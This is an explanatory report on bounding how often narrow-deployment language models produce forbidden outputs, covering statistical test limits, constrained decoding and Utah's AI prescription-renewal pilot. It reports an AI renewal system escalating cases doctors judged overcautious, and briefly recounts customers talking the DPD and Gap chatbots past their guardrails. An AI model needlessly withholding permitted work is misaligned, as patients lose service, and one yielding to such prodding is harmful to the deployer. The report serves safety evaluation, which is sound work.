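# Safety guarantees for language model outputs in narrow deployments

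## What a guarantee about a model's outputs says

A large language model is a program that continues text. To answer a request, it writes one small piece at a time, picking each piece at random according to probabilities learned in training. Organisations that once offered these models only as general chatbots now also use them for single jobs, such as tracking parcels, explaining a refund policy or renewing prescriptions. A safety guarantee for such a system is an upper limit, proved mathematically or supported by statistics, on how often its outputs can break a written rule. A parcel chatbot has far fewer legitimate outputs than a general assistant, so it may be possible to give a guarantee for the chatbot that nobody could give for the assistant. Whether it is possible depends on how narrow the job is and what the guarantee limits.

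The usual evidence of safety is a test score or a good record in service. The parcel firm DPD had a good record. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that the firm had run AI in its customer chat "successfully for a number of years" when, in January 2024, a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, got the chatbot to write a haiku against the company, call DPD the worst delivery firm in the world and swear. *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that the chatbot first replied that it was not allowed to swear, then swore when Beauchamp asked it to. DPD blamed a system update from the day before and switched off the AI part of the chat.

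The years of good service did not help because they came from the system before the update, and because most earlier customers had presumably wanted their parcels, whereas Beauchamp wanted to see what the chatbot could be talked into. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* that deployers would ideally have a mathematical guarantee that holds even against such a user.

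### From the next token to the whole answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each step, it uses the request (the prompt) and the text it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a marker that ends the answer or reaches a length limit.

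The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write it in essentially this form, with x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the answer y:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and the model gives "It" a probability of 0.4 as the first token, "is" a probability of 0.5 after "It", and "delayed" a probability of 0.1 after "It is". The probability that the answer begins with "It is delayed" is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02. All three probabilities may change with the prompt, and they also depend on temperature, a setting that raises or lowers the chances of unlikely tokens. In one example from Nazeri and colleagues, sampling from the same model with the same prompt produced no harmful answers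 at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

The formula that computes a language model's token probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, the model can therefore produce any string up to the length limit, including strings that the developers trained it to avoid. Training can make the probability of those strings very small, but reducing it to exactly zero requires an added mechanism that blocks them.

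### Outputs, rules and guards

The output space of a deployed system is the set of all outputs it can produce. If the software lets the model choose only among "approve", "refuse" and "refer to a doctor", the output space has 3 members, and a person can inspect all of them. If the model can write freely for 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph, from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. That is far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰, and too many for anyone to inspect one by one.

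A specification is a written rule that determines which outputs or actions are permitted and which are forbidden. Everything it rules out makes up the forbidden set. Emde and colleagues include off-topic strings that carry some risk in this set, but leave out meaningless strings of tokens. For a health chatbot, the set includes advice on tax fraud but not gibberish.

A guard is a program that checks each output before it reaches the user and either passes or blocks it. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and permissive if it passes every permitted one. A guard can be sound by blocking everything, which makes the chatbot useless, or permissive by passing everything, which protects nobody. A claim of soundness therefore means little without the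 false rejection rate, the share of permitted outputs that the guard blocks.

Amer and colleagues point out that those rejections can do harm by withholding a warning or remedy, and the specification may not count that harm. For example, a health chatbot that declines to answer a question about chest pain could harm the user without breaking a rule about staying on topic.

Any cap on length makes the output space finite, and then a guard that is both sound and permissive exists in principle: a table that lists every string with its verdict. For the three-option menu, someone could write that table on a card. For free text it would have 10⁴⁷⁰ rows, so the guard has to rely on some shorter test, and the trouble is in finding one that gives the same verdicts. (With no cap on length, some specifications admit no such guard at all.)

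### The four parts of a guarantee

Two guarantees with the same figure, say one in a million, can differ greatly in value. To compare them, a reader needs to know what each one limits, who or what decides what counts as a violation, which inputs it covers and how strong it is.

A guarantee may limit the probability of one particular string, the probability that the answer is any string in a set, or an action the system carries out, such as a payment. A limit on one string is much weaker than a limit on the set, because someone who wants a plan for tax fraud could use any of a billion possible wordings.

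The guarantee covers only what the judge flags as a violation. Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or human moderators. A word list flags every answer that contains a listed word, even if the answer warns against the thing named, and it misses paraphrases. The failure rate for the same set of answers also depends on how a violation is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) computes failure rates under a strict definition that counts only harmful answers, a wider one that adds answers in which the model failed to refuse, and a third that also includes gibberish.

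A guarantee may cover one fixed prompt, prompts drawn from a stated distribution, such as the questions customers asked last month, or every prompt anyone could type, including text written to break the system. A guarantee over a distribution is called average-case. Split conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled examples, gives guarantees of this kind.

Amer and colleagues show why the gap between these two is wide. Let α be the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the least damage that such an output does. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, whatever the error rate on ordinary traffic. If one use in a thousand is an attack and half the attacks succeed, forbidden outputs get through at least once in 2,000 uses on average, even if ordinary customers would see one only once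 in a million uses. They therefore recommend that a rule about outputs state the error rate it tolerates, the distribution of use and the adversary it assumes.

A small output space does not remove this problem. The menu has only three options, but the patrients' messages and records that go into the system are unlimited, and there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. None of the three options is always wrong. "Approve" is right for one patient and dangerous for another, so the specification has to define which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The restriction guarantees that the answer is one of the three, but how often it is the wrong one has to be determined by other means.

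From strongest to weakest, a guarantee can offer certainty, a proved limit on a probability, or a limit on a probability that holds only with a stated confidence because it is based on a sample, which may be unrepresentative by chance. In the rest of this report, "certificate" means a proved upper limit on the probability of an output, together with the assumptions it depends on.

The table compares three guarantees: a sampling test that Nazeri and colleagues review, a single-string certificate from Emde and colleagues, and an action monitor from Amer and colleagues.

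| Guarantee | What it limits | Judge | Inputs covered | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling test | Chance of any forbidden answer | Word list, classifier or people | One fixed prompt | A probability, with stated confidence |
| Single-string certificate | Chance of one given string | None needed, since the string is given | Every prompt | A proved probability |
| Action monitor | Actions on a list | The list | Every prompt | Certainty, if the monitor observes every action and can stop it |

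The "if" in the last row is typical, because certainty always rests on assumptions about the surrounding system, including the mundane one that someone has set the guard up properly. EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* reports that users got the clothing retailer's chatbot to discuss sex toys. Its supplier, Sierra, said the chatbot's guardrails had been "inadvertently misconfigured" and that its detection system had stopped the same person's attempts on its other clients' chatbots. A proof about the guard would not have helped Gap, because it would have assumed the guard was configured correctly.

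### What a clean test record can establish

When nobody can prove a limit on a model's failure rate, testers sample its outputs. They often find no failures, which supports a weaker conclusion than a failure rate of zero. That conclusion takes two lines to derive.

Let p be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean record very unlikely, so the tester looks for the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%, and rules out everything above it. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

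upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the one-sided 95% upper limit. Medicine has long used the approximation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the "rule of 3" in the medical literature back to 1975 and describes it as a regulatory requirement for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown.

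| Clean trials, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The row for 520 trials corresponds to AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses as a running example. A model that refuses all 520 could still fail on thousands of every million requests of the same kind.

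The 95% describes the reliability of the test method. If the true failure rate is above the upper limit, the method will produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular system is safe, because calculating that would require an assumption, made before the test, about how likely each failure rate is. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets a software agent act unattended after ten clean approvals by a person. The observed failure rate is then zero, and the upper limit is 26%. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would put the chance of failure on the eleventh run at 1 in 12.

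Some authors quote a two-sided version, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and comes to about 3.7/n. Nazeri and colleagues use it in an experiment that shows how far apart the grades of strength can be. They asked Microsoft's Phi-4 model a question about an explosive, and their judge flagged any answer that named one of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for about a dozen answers, sampling found no violations and gave an upper limit of 0.264 with 95% confidence. They then used the same budget for a search, which follows the continuations most likely to become harmful and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The search can miss harmful answers but cannot overcount them, so the sum is a sound lower bound, meaning that the true probability is never below it. At a temperature of 1.0, the sum was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This proves that the model can give a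 harmful answer, but a safety guarantee needs an upper limit, and one of about 1 in 4 is nearly worthless.

More trials lower the upper limit slowly, but they do not make the assumptions true. Kaur names three conditions for carrying a test result over to deployment: enough trials, test inputs that represent real use, and good behaviour that extends beyond the prompts tested. The formula covers only the first. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* raises similar objections to its own ten-approvals calculation: the trials are not independent, they are not drawn from the population of actions the agent will later take, and they measure failures while a person is reviewing, whereas the operator needs to know what happens after review stops.

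Testing for rare harms takes an impractical number of trials. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, that it has a given harm rate and that it has half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot shift the odds between them by a factor of two. Testing is much more informative about common harms. If the higher rate is 1%, 520 clean prompts shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even one failure among the 520 would favour the lower rate, though less strongly, because we would expect about five at the higher rate. Test scores are therefore somewhat trustworthy for frequent failures on ordinary inputs.

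### Adding up small risks

A small risk per answer becomes a large one over many answers. The union bound gives an upper limit on the total risk: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. The bound holds even when the events are not independent, so it is useful where users copy each other's tricks.

Over many uses, the sum in the union bound is the expected number of failures, which is the number of uses times the failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* considers an agent whose failure rate is at most 0.5% per action. At that limit, the expected number of failures in 1,000 unattended actions is 5. The union bound then limits the probability of at least one failure to 5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. If the actions are independent, that probability is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%,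 so a low limit per action can still allow near-certain failure over the life of the deployment.

The calculation is harder for tasks with several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages, where testers start an AI agent ten times at each stage and it fails all forty times. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the stages it has passed, the limit is only 10. Both limits assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than it was in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test does not check this assumption.

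The union bound extends limits on single strings to a limit on the whole forbidden set by adding up the limits for all the strings in it. Emde and colleagues state this sum but do not use it, because nobody can list the set and its size grows exponentially with the length of the answers. If a forbidden set held 10⁴⁰⁰ strings and each had a certified limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the sum would be 10³⁰⁰. Emde and colleagues instead use the largest limit on any single string in a finite sample of forbidden answers.

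Emde and colleagues' own example shows a drawback of that choice. A deployer handles 10 requests per second, about 315 million a year, and can tolerate one answer a year from a sampled set of forbidden answers. They recommend a limit of about 10⁻⁹. A proof is appealing because supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 3 billion trials without a forbidden answer, or nine and a half years of the deployer's traffic. But the limit applies to each string separately. If the set holds 1,000 strings, the union bound allows a total of 10⁻⁶ per request, which is up to 315 forbidden answers a year. To be sure of at most one, the deployer would need a limit near 3 × 10⁻¹² on each string, and the guarantee still wouldn't cover strings left out of the sample. If outputs are restricted to a menu of three options, the sum has at most three terms and no sampling is needed.

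## Answers forced into a fixed format

The simplest way to keep a model to a three-option menu is to describe the menu in the prompt, but models often don't follow such instructions. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six open-weight models to answer reasoning questions in one of four document formats, and only 55.7% of the answers had a valid format. In constrained decoding, before drawing each token, the software removes every candidate that would break the format.

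### How the filter works

Suppose the permitted answers are "approve", "deny" and "refer". Before any request arrives, the software compiles this list into a state machine, a chart of positions and the moves allowed from each. The start position allows the letters "a", "d" and "r". Only "e" may follow "d", and after "deny" the only move left is to stop.

Larger formats work in much the same way. A common one is a JSON schema, which lists the fields of a data record and the type of value each may hold. Formats with nested brackets, such as most programming languages, need a grammar and a parser that tracks which brackets are still open.

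Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the loop that then runs for each answer:

1. The software updates its position in the state machine to match the text so far.
2. It finds every token in the vocabulary that leaves at least one permitted answer within reach. This list is the mask.
3. The model computes its usual probabilities.
4. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining ones by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
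5. It draws a token, appends it and returns to step 1, until it draws the end marker.

Step 2 is the hard one to program, because a model's tokens do not line up with the units of a grammar. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this token misalignment. If the vocabulary contains "d", "de", "den", "deny" and "dep", the mask has to allow the first four at the start and block "dep".

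Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* why the loop guarantees that every finished output is a permitted answer. The text starts empty, and an empty text can be extended into a permitted answer. At each step, the mask allows only tokens that keep this possible, and it allows the end marker only when the text is already a permitted answer.

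This argument does not depend on the prompt or on the model's probabilities, so it gives an every-prompt guarantee of the strongest grade. The probability of a finished output outside the format is exactly zero. With such a mask, DPD's chatbot could not have produced a haiku, but it also could not have held much of a conversation.

The filter doesn't have to slow the system down. In tests by Geng and colleagues, a model took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without a filter and 6 to 9 with an engine called Guidance, which was faster because it fills in tokens wherever the format leaves no choice. With another engine, Outlines, the model took 30 to 47 milliseconds.

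### Unfinished outputs and faulty engines

The guarantee covers only finished outputs. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) note in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models* that most software caps the number of tokens and returns whatever text exists when generation reaches the cap. Half a JSON record is usually harmless, because the receiving program cannot read it. A truncated number is riskier. If the format permits any whole number, a dose cut off after "10" looks complete even if the next token would have been another zero. The software therefore has to check that the end marker appeared and discard the output if it did not.

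Some outputs would never finish without a length limit. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, mention models that keep opening brackets and never complete a valid answer, even though the format allows every step.

Generation can also reach a dead end, where no token is left, if a second filter interferes with the mask. Many systems keep only the most likely tokens at each step. Iturbide and colleagues combined such a filter, set to 200 tokens, with a mask that allowed only numbers between 0 and 1. With GPT-2, an old and small model, about 43% of the probability led to a dead end, where none of the 200 tokens fitted the format. Their fix is to go back one token, block the choice that led to the dead end, and try again. A dead end makes the system less useful but not less safe, since the user gets an error message instead of a forbidden output.

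A faulty engine is more dangerous because it can pass forbidden outputs without warning. Geng and colleagues ran four open-source engines on the official test suite for JSON schemas, which has 45 categories. They call an engine under-constrained if it allows an invalid record (not sound, in the terms used for guards) and over-constrained if it blocks a valid one (not permissive). XGrammar allowed at least one invalid record in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in 1.

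They also tried about 10,000 schemas from real software. The table shows how many each of three engines accepted, and how often its output was valid for those schemas.

| Engine | Accepted, 10–30 fields | Valid if accepted | Accepted, 100–500 fields | Valid if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 96% | 60% | 69% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 87% | 69% | 41% |
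| OpenAI | 30% | 97% | 9% | 100% |

The figures date from January 2025, and the rows are only roughly comparable because some failures are timeouts and OpenAI's engine ran with a different model. OpenAI's approach is still the right one for safety, because it rejected most schemas and its outputs almost always matched those it accepted. In the 2026 experiments by Lee and colleagues, masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, still short of the 100% that the proof guarantees for finished outputs.

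Deployers often cannot inspect the engine that enforces the format. Masking needs the model's probabilities at every step, and *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that OpenAI's service did not provide them. OpenAI and Google now run the masking themselves, so their customers depend on those companies' engines. A simple precaution is to run an ordinary format checker on each finished output, which takes one line of code for a menu of three allowed words.

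### How masking turns doubt into a decision

Even a perfect mask can mislead. Suppose a patient's record contradicts itself and the menu offers only "approve" and "deny". The model gives "approve" a probability of 0.02 and "deny" 0.01. The other 0.97 goes to free text expressing doubt, such as a remark that the two dosages in the record do not match. The mask removes the 0.97 and divides the rest by 0.03:

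approve: 0.02 / 0.03 = 67%  
deny: 0.01 / 0.03 = 33%

The system now approves two such requests in three, and the doctor or pharmacist who receives the answer sees no sign of doubt.

Adding "refer to a person" to the allowed answers helps only if the model gives that option enough probability. Suppose the prompt explains the option and the model gives it a probability of 0.60, with the probabilities of "approve" and "deny" unchanged. With masking, the system then refers 95% of such cases and approves 3%. If the developers add the option to the mask but don't mention it in the prompt, the model might give it a probability of only 0.001. The system then refers 3% of cases and approves 65%, almost as many as before. Lee and colleagues left out the combination of a mask and a prompt with no format instructions because it produced incoherent output.

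The software could also record the total of 0.03 before it renormalises, and send a case to a person whenever that total is low. This check is useful but crude, because the total can be low even when the answer is clear. For example, a model that strongly favours "I approve this renewal" gives the bare word "approve" a low probability.

### Masking looks only one token ahead

Answers longer than one token can be distorted in a second way when the format is enforced one token at a time. Suppose the format permits only "Continue at the current dose" and "Stop". The model gives "Continue" a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "Stop" a probability of 0.1. After "Continue", the model would nearly always write "only after a blood test", which the format does not permit. The permitted ending has a probability of just 0.01. After "Stop", the answer always ends there. The model therefore gives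 the full answer "Continue at the current dose" a probability of 0.009, against 0.1 for "Stop", but sampling within the format produces "Continue at the current dose" 90% of the time.

Both tokens can begin a permitted answer, so the mask leaves their probabilities alone. It picks "Continue" 90% of the time and then forces the ending "at the current dose". The model's own probabilities for the two complete answers are very different:

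Continue at the current dose: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009  
Stop: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The two permitted answers have a combined probability of 0.109, and between them the model gives "Continue at the current dose" 8% and "Stop" 92%. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), the problem occurs because the software commits to a beginning even when most of its likely endings are invalid. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give an example with 17 equally likely valid strings, where masking produces one particular string half the time.

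Grammar-aligned decoding corrects this. It multiplies each token's probability by c, the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would end up with a valid answer. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, give the rule as

aligned probability of a token = P(token) × c(token) / sum of P(t) × c(t) over all tokens t

In the example, this gives "Continue" a probability of 0.009 / 0.109, or 8%. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines the aim as keeping the relative probabilities of valid answers the same as under the unmasked model.

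Computing c is difficult because it is a sum over every possible continuation. Rejection sampling avoids this by letting the model write freely and discarding invalid answers until a valid one appears. The result follows the aligned distribution exactly, but the expected number of attempts is 1 divided by the share of answers that are valid, as *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes. The dosage example would take about 9 attempts. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked a model for test scripts in a strict format, only 2 out of 500 were valid.

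Newer methods take less computation. Parys and colleagues store every invalid beginning found in an attempt and exclude it from later ones, which keeps the distribution exact. On 1,034 questions to be turned into database queries, the method got 57.8% right, against 52.5% for masking, and needed 1.11 attempts per question. It works less well when a rule concerns something late in the answer, because each failed attempt then rules out very little. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a masked answer, cut it at a random point and generate a new ending. They then choose between the old and new versions using a rule that compares their probabilities. Over many rounds, the result approaches the aligned distribution.

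Özgü and colleagues estimate c with a small separate model, trained on 1,000 free outputs for each grammar. On average, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the aligned one than masking did, by a standard measure of distance, and took at most 1.25 times as long. Their method adjusts only tokens that the mask already allows, so the output is still guaranteed to fit the format. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model itself with the mask on.

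None of these methods can produce an answer that the format lacks. In the dosage example, the model put 89% of its probability on continuing after a blood test, which the format doesn't allow. Masking mostly produces the answer to continue without the test, and aligned decoding mostly produces the answer to stop the drug. In the approve-or-deny example, if each answer is a single token, aligned decoding changes nothing, because 67% and 33% are already the model's relative probabilities. The remedy in both cases is to add the missing answer to the format.

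### Code that has to compile

Programming is a harder test of constrained decoding because the set of permitted outputs is infinite and the rules are complicated. Before a TypeScript program can run, a compiler checks it for errors, including type errors such as passing a number to a function that expects text. Mündler and colleagues found that type errors made up 94% of the compilation errors in model-written TypeScript. Grammars cannot express type rules in general, so the researchers built a checker that searches for a way to complete each partial program correctly. If a function needs text and the program has supplied a number, the checker allows the model to add a conversion to text and blocks a closing bracket that would pass the number unconverted.

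They tested six open-weight models on two sets of short exercises. When the models wrote programs from a description, compilation errors fell by 75% on one set and 56% on the other. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, and the median time per program rose by 39% and 52% respectively. The design favoured the method somewhat because they kept any program that compiled without the mask and used the mask only to redo those that didn't.

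Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same checker to every program from the start, with the same six models. Unmasked generation passed more tests than masked generation in nearly every configuration. At the lowest temperature, masking lowered the score of the strongest model, Qwen-2.5 32B, from 82.3% to 72.3% on one set of exercises. The checker covers only part of TypeScript and rejects some valid programs, such as those that call a function defined further down. When it blocked the likely continuation, models went on to produce improbable text and often ran out of time or tokens. Apart from these unfinished programs, only 0.69% of the masked outputs were invalid.

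The checker was therefore close to sound but not permissive, which did more harm than just excluding a few valid programs. Biagiola and colleagues also varied how much of a language's syntax the checker accepted. A complete checker raised the share of correct programs by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one, while incomplete checkers cut it by as much as 97%. A prescription menu that omits a common legitimate answer may do similar damage, because the probability of that answer shifts to the options that remain.

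Compiling is also a weak standard. Of the programs Qwen-2.5 32B wrote with masking, 90.9% compiled and 72.3% passed their tests, so about one in five of the programs that compiled failed their tests.

### The effect of a format on accuracy

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. The six open-weight models they tested answered 61.5% of questions correctly in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. The best remedy was to let the model answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but used roughly twice as many tokens.

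Three of the four commercial models tested scored the same or only slightly lower when the prompt merely requested a format. But one of these three, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 59 points lower in mathematics when a mask enforced XML, a format with labelled tags. Its outputs fully satisfied the format, but in the answer field it wrote phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and did no calculation.

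Findings on whether a fixed format lowers accuracy can conflict, even within one model family. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format, while the smaller Haiku lost 36 points under structured output. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5 on their questions. *Capacity, Not Format* suggests that formats hurt when a task is already near the limit of what the model can do, which would explain both results. Geng and colleagues measured small gains from masking on school arithmetic, from 80.1% to as much as 83.8%, using a format with a reasoning field before the answer. Because the effect varies, a deployer has to measure it on the actual task.

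In *Capacity, Not Format*, delaying the format until after the reasoning recovered 80–87% of the loss, which agrees with the two-call result. This is probably the best arrangement for a narrow deployment, but the reasoning is free text and the guarantee covers only the final choice. The software must therefore keep the reasoning away from the user and from any program that might act on it.

### Which harms a format can exclude

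A format can exclude any harm that a program can recognise from the output alone. If the schema lists the permitted drugs, as in the Utah renewals in the next section, the system cannot output an unlisted one. A grammar can allow only the permitted doses for each drug. It can also exclude malformed commands, or omit the delete command from a database language.

As with the three-option menu, the guarantee does not prevent the model from choosing the wrong item on the list. Developers can reduce that risk by having ordinary code build a new list for each request, leaving out drugs to which the patient's record shows an allergy. The guarantee then also covers recorded allergies, but it is only as reliable as the record.

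A format also does not restrict what the model writes in a free-text field. A schema may fix the drug, the dose and the decision but still include a "note to patient", so a valid record can contain an instruction to double the dose. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores the values in the fields as well as compliance with the schema, since a compliant record can still be wrong. A single free-text field of 100 tokens again allows the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible strings of free text. Developers can restrict the text by replacing the field with a choice among prewritten messages, but the system then cannot explain anything unusual. Even then, someone who collects many permitted answers may be able to piece together information that no single answer reveals.

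## Prescription renewals in Utah: a short list of decisions checked by doctors

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system could renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the US. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reports that the system had started doing so in December. The system belongs to Doctronic, which offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label of a medicine they already take and answer the chatbot's questions. The system then either sends a renewal to their pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) gives the fee as $4.

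The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the state and the company signed it in October 2025. The system may renew prescriptions for any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them.

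The system therefore has four choices for any one prescription: three durations and a referral. Across the whole list, that makes 192 × 3 + 1 = 577 possible decisions, few enough for a person to read in a few minutes. This count excludes the chatbot's conversation with the patient, which is free text.

### What the list can rule out

Ordinary code can block renewals of unlisted drugs whatever the patient types, which is an every-prompt guarantee. Similar checks can enforce the three durations and the ban on controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page on the pilot, mentions "hard stops" for controlled substances. The signed agreement forbids Doctronic to renew unlisted drugs but does not specify how the software must enforce this, whether by constrained decoding or by a check on the finished decision.

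The ban on changing a treatment is harder to enforce because it depends on records. The system reads the drug and dose from the patient's photograph, then looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy data. If it finds a different dose or schedule, it has to refer the case to a doctor. Code can guarantee that a renewal matches the latest prescription on file, but not that the doctor still wants the patient to take the drug. For example, a hospital may have stopped the drug last week, and the pharmacy data may still show it as active.

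As with the three-option menu, the list of decisions cannot determine whether a renewal is right for a particular patient. The agreement requires the system to ask about eight topics, including side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. The system then applies clinical guidelines to the answers. Doctors have to review a sample of its decisions to measure its error rate.

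### Which cases doctors review

The agreement divides this work into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the prescription goes out |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| Three | All later ones | 5–10% of renewals | Monthly |

The signed text sets the first phase at 250 patients overall, as *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also reports, and requires a review of every decision for the next 1,000. Other press reports describe the phases differently. Medical Economics reports that doctors review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives a similar account. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only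 10% of cases in phase two. The state can amend the plan in writing, so practice may have changed since it was signed.

The list sorts its drugs into nine classes, so a rule of 250 per class would require at least 2,250 advance reviews. The agreement instead sets a total of 250 patients for all 192 drugs, an average of about 1.3 per drug. Common drugs will account for most of those patients, and some drugs could enter phase two before a doctor has reviewed any of their renewals. Even if the patients were spread evenly over the nine classes, each class would have about 28. By the zero-failure formula, 28 cases without a failure support an upper limit of 10% on the failure rate.

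### What the doctors found

The state published results for the first five months in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the same main percentages. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97%. Among the escalated cases, doctors considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. Applied to 1,000 cases, these percentages give:

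| System's decision | Doctors' view | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 87 |

If "overcautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription, the system held back 87 of about 785 acceptable renewals, a false rejection rate of 11%. The harm is modest because a doctor takes over those cases.

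The 97% figure needs more careful interpretation because Doctronic sent a case to a second doctor only if the first had not approved it. The second doctor could add approvals but not overturn any, so the second round could only raise the figure.

The score depends on whether a renewal needs approval from one doctor or both. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor held back 9, and the second approved 6 of those. If the second doctor had also reviewed the other 91 and was as strict as the first, the second would have held back about 6 of them. Roughly 85% of renewals would then have approval from both doctors, 12% from only one, and 3% from neither. The score would be 97% if one approval is enough and about 85% if a renewal needs two.

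In this calculation, the two doctors agree with each other 88% of the time, about as often as the first doctor agreed with the AI. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes the same comparison and reports equal rates. Much of the disagreement with the AI may therefore be ordinary variation between doctors. But if doctors differ this much, one doctor's approval is weak evidence that a renewal is safe.

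The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists how often doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark but doesn't set a rate the system must reach. Utah was stricter with another company, Legion, whose renewal system must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. If both pilots measure agreement the same way, neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's thresholds.

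Later data, covering January to September, come from Doctronic's reports to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the broadcaster KUER published them in October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, there were safety concerns and both doctors disagreed with the AI.

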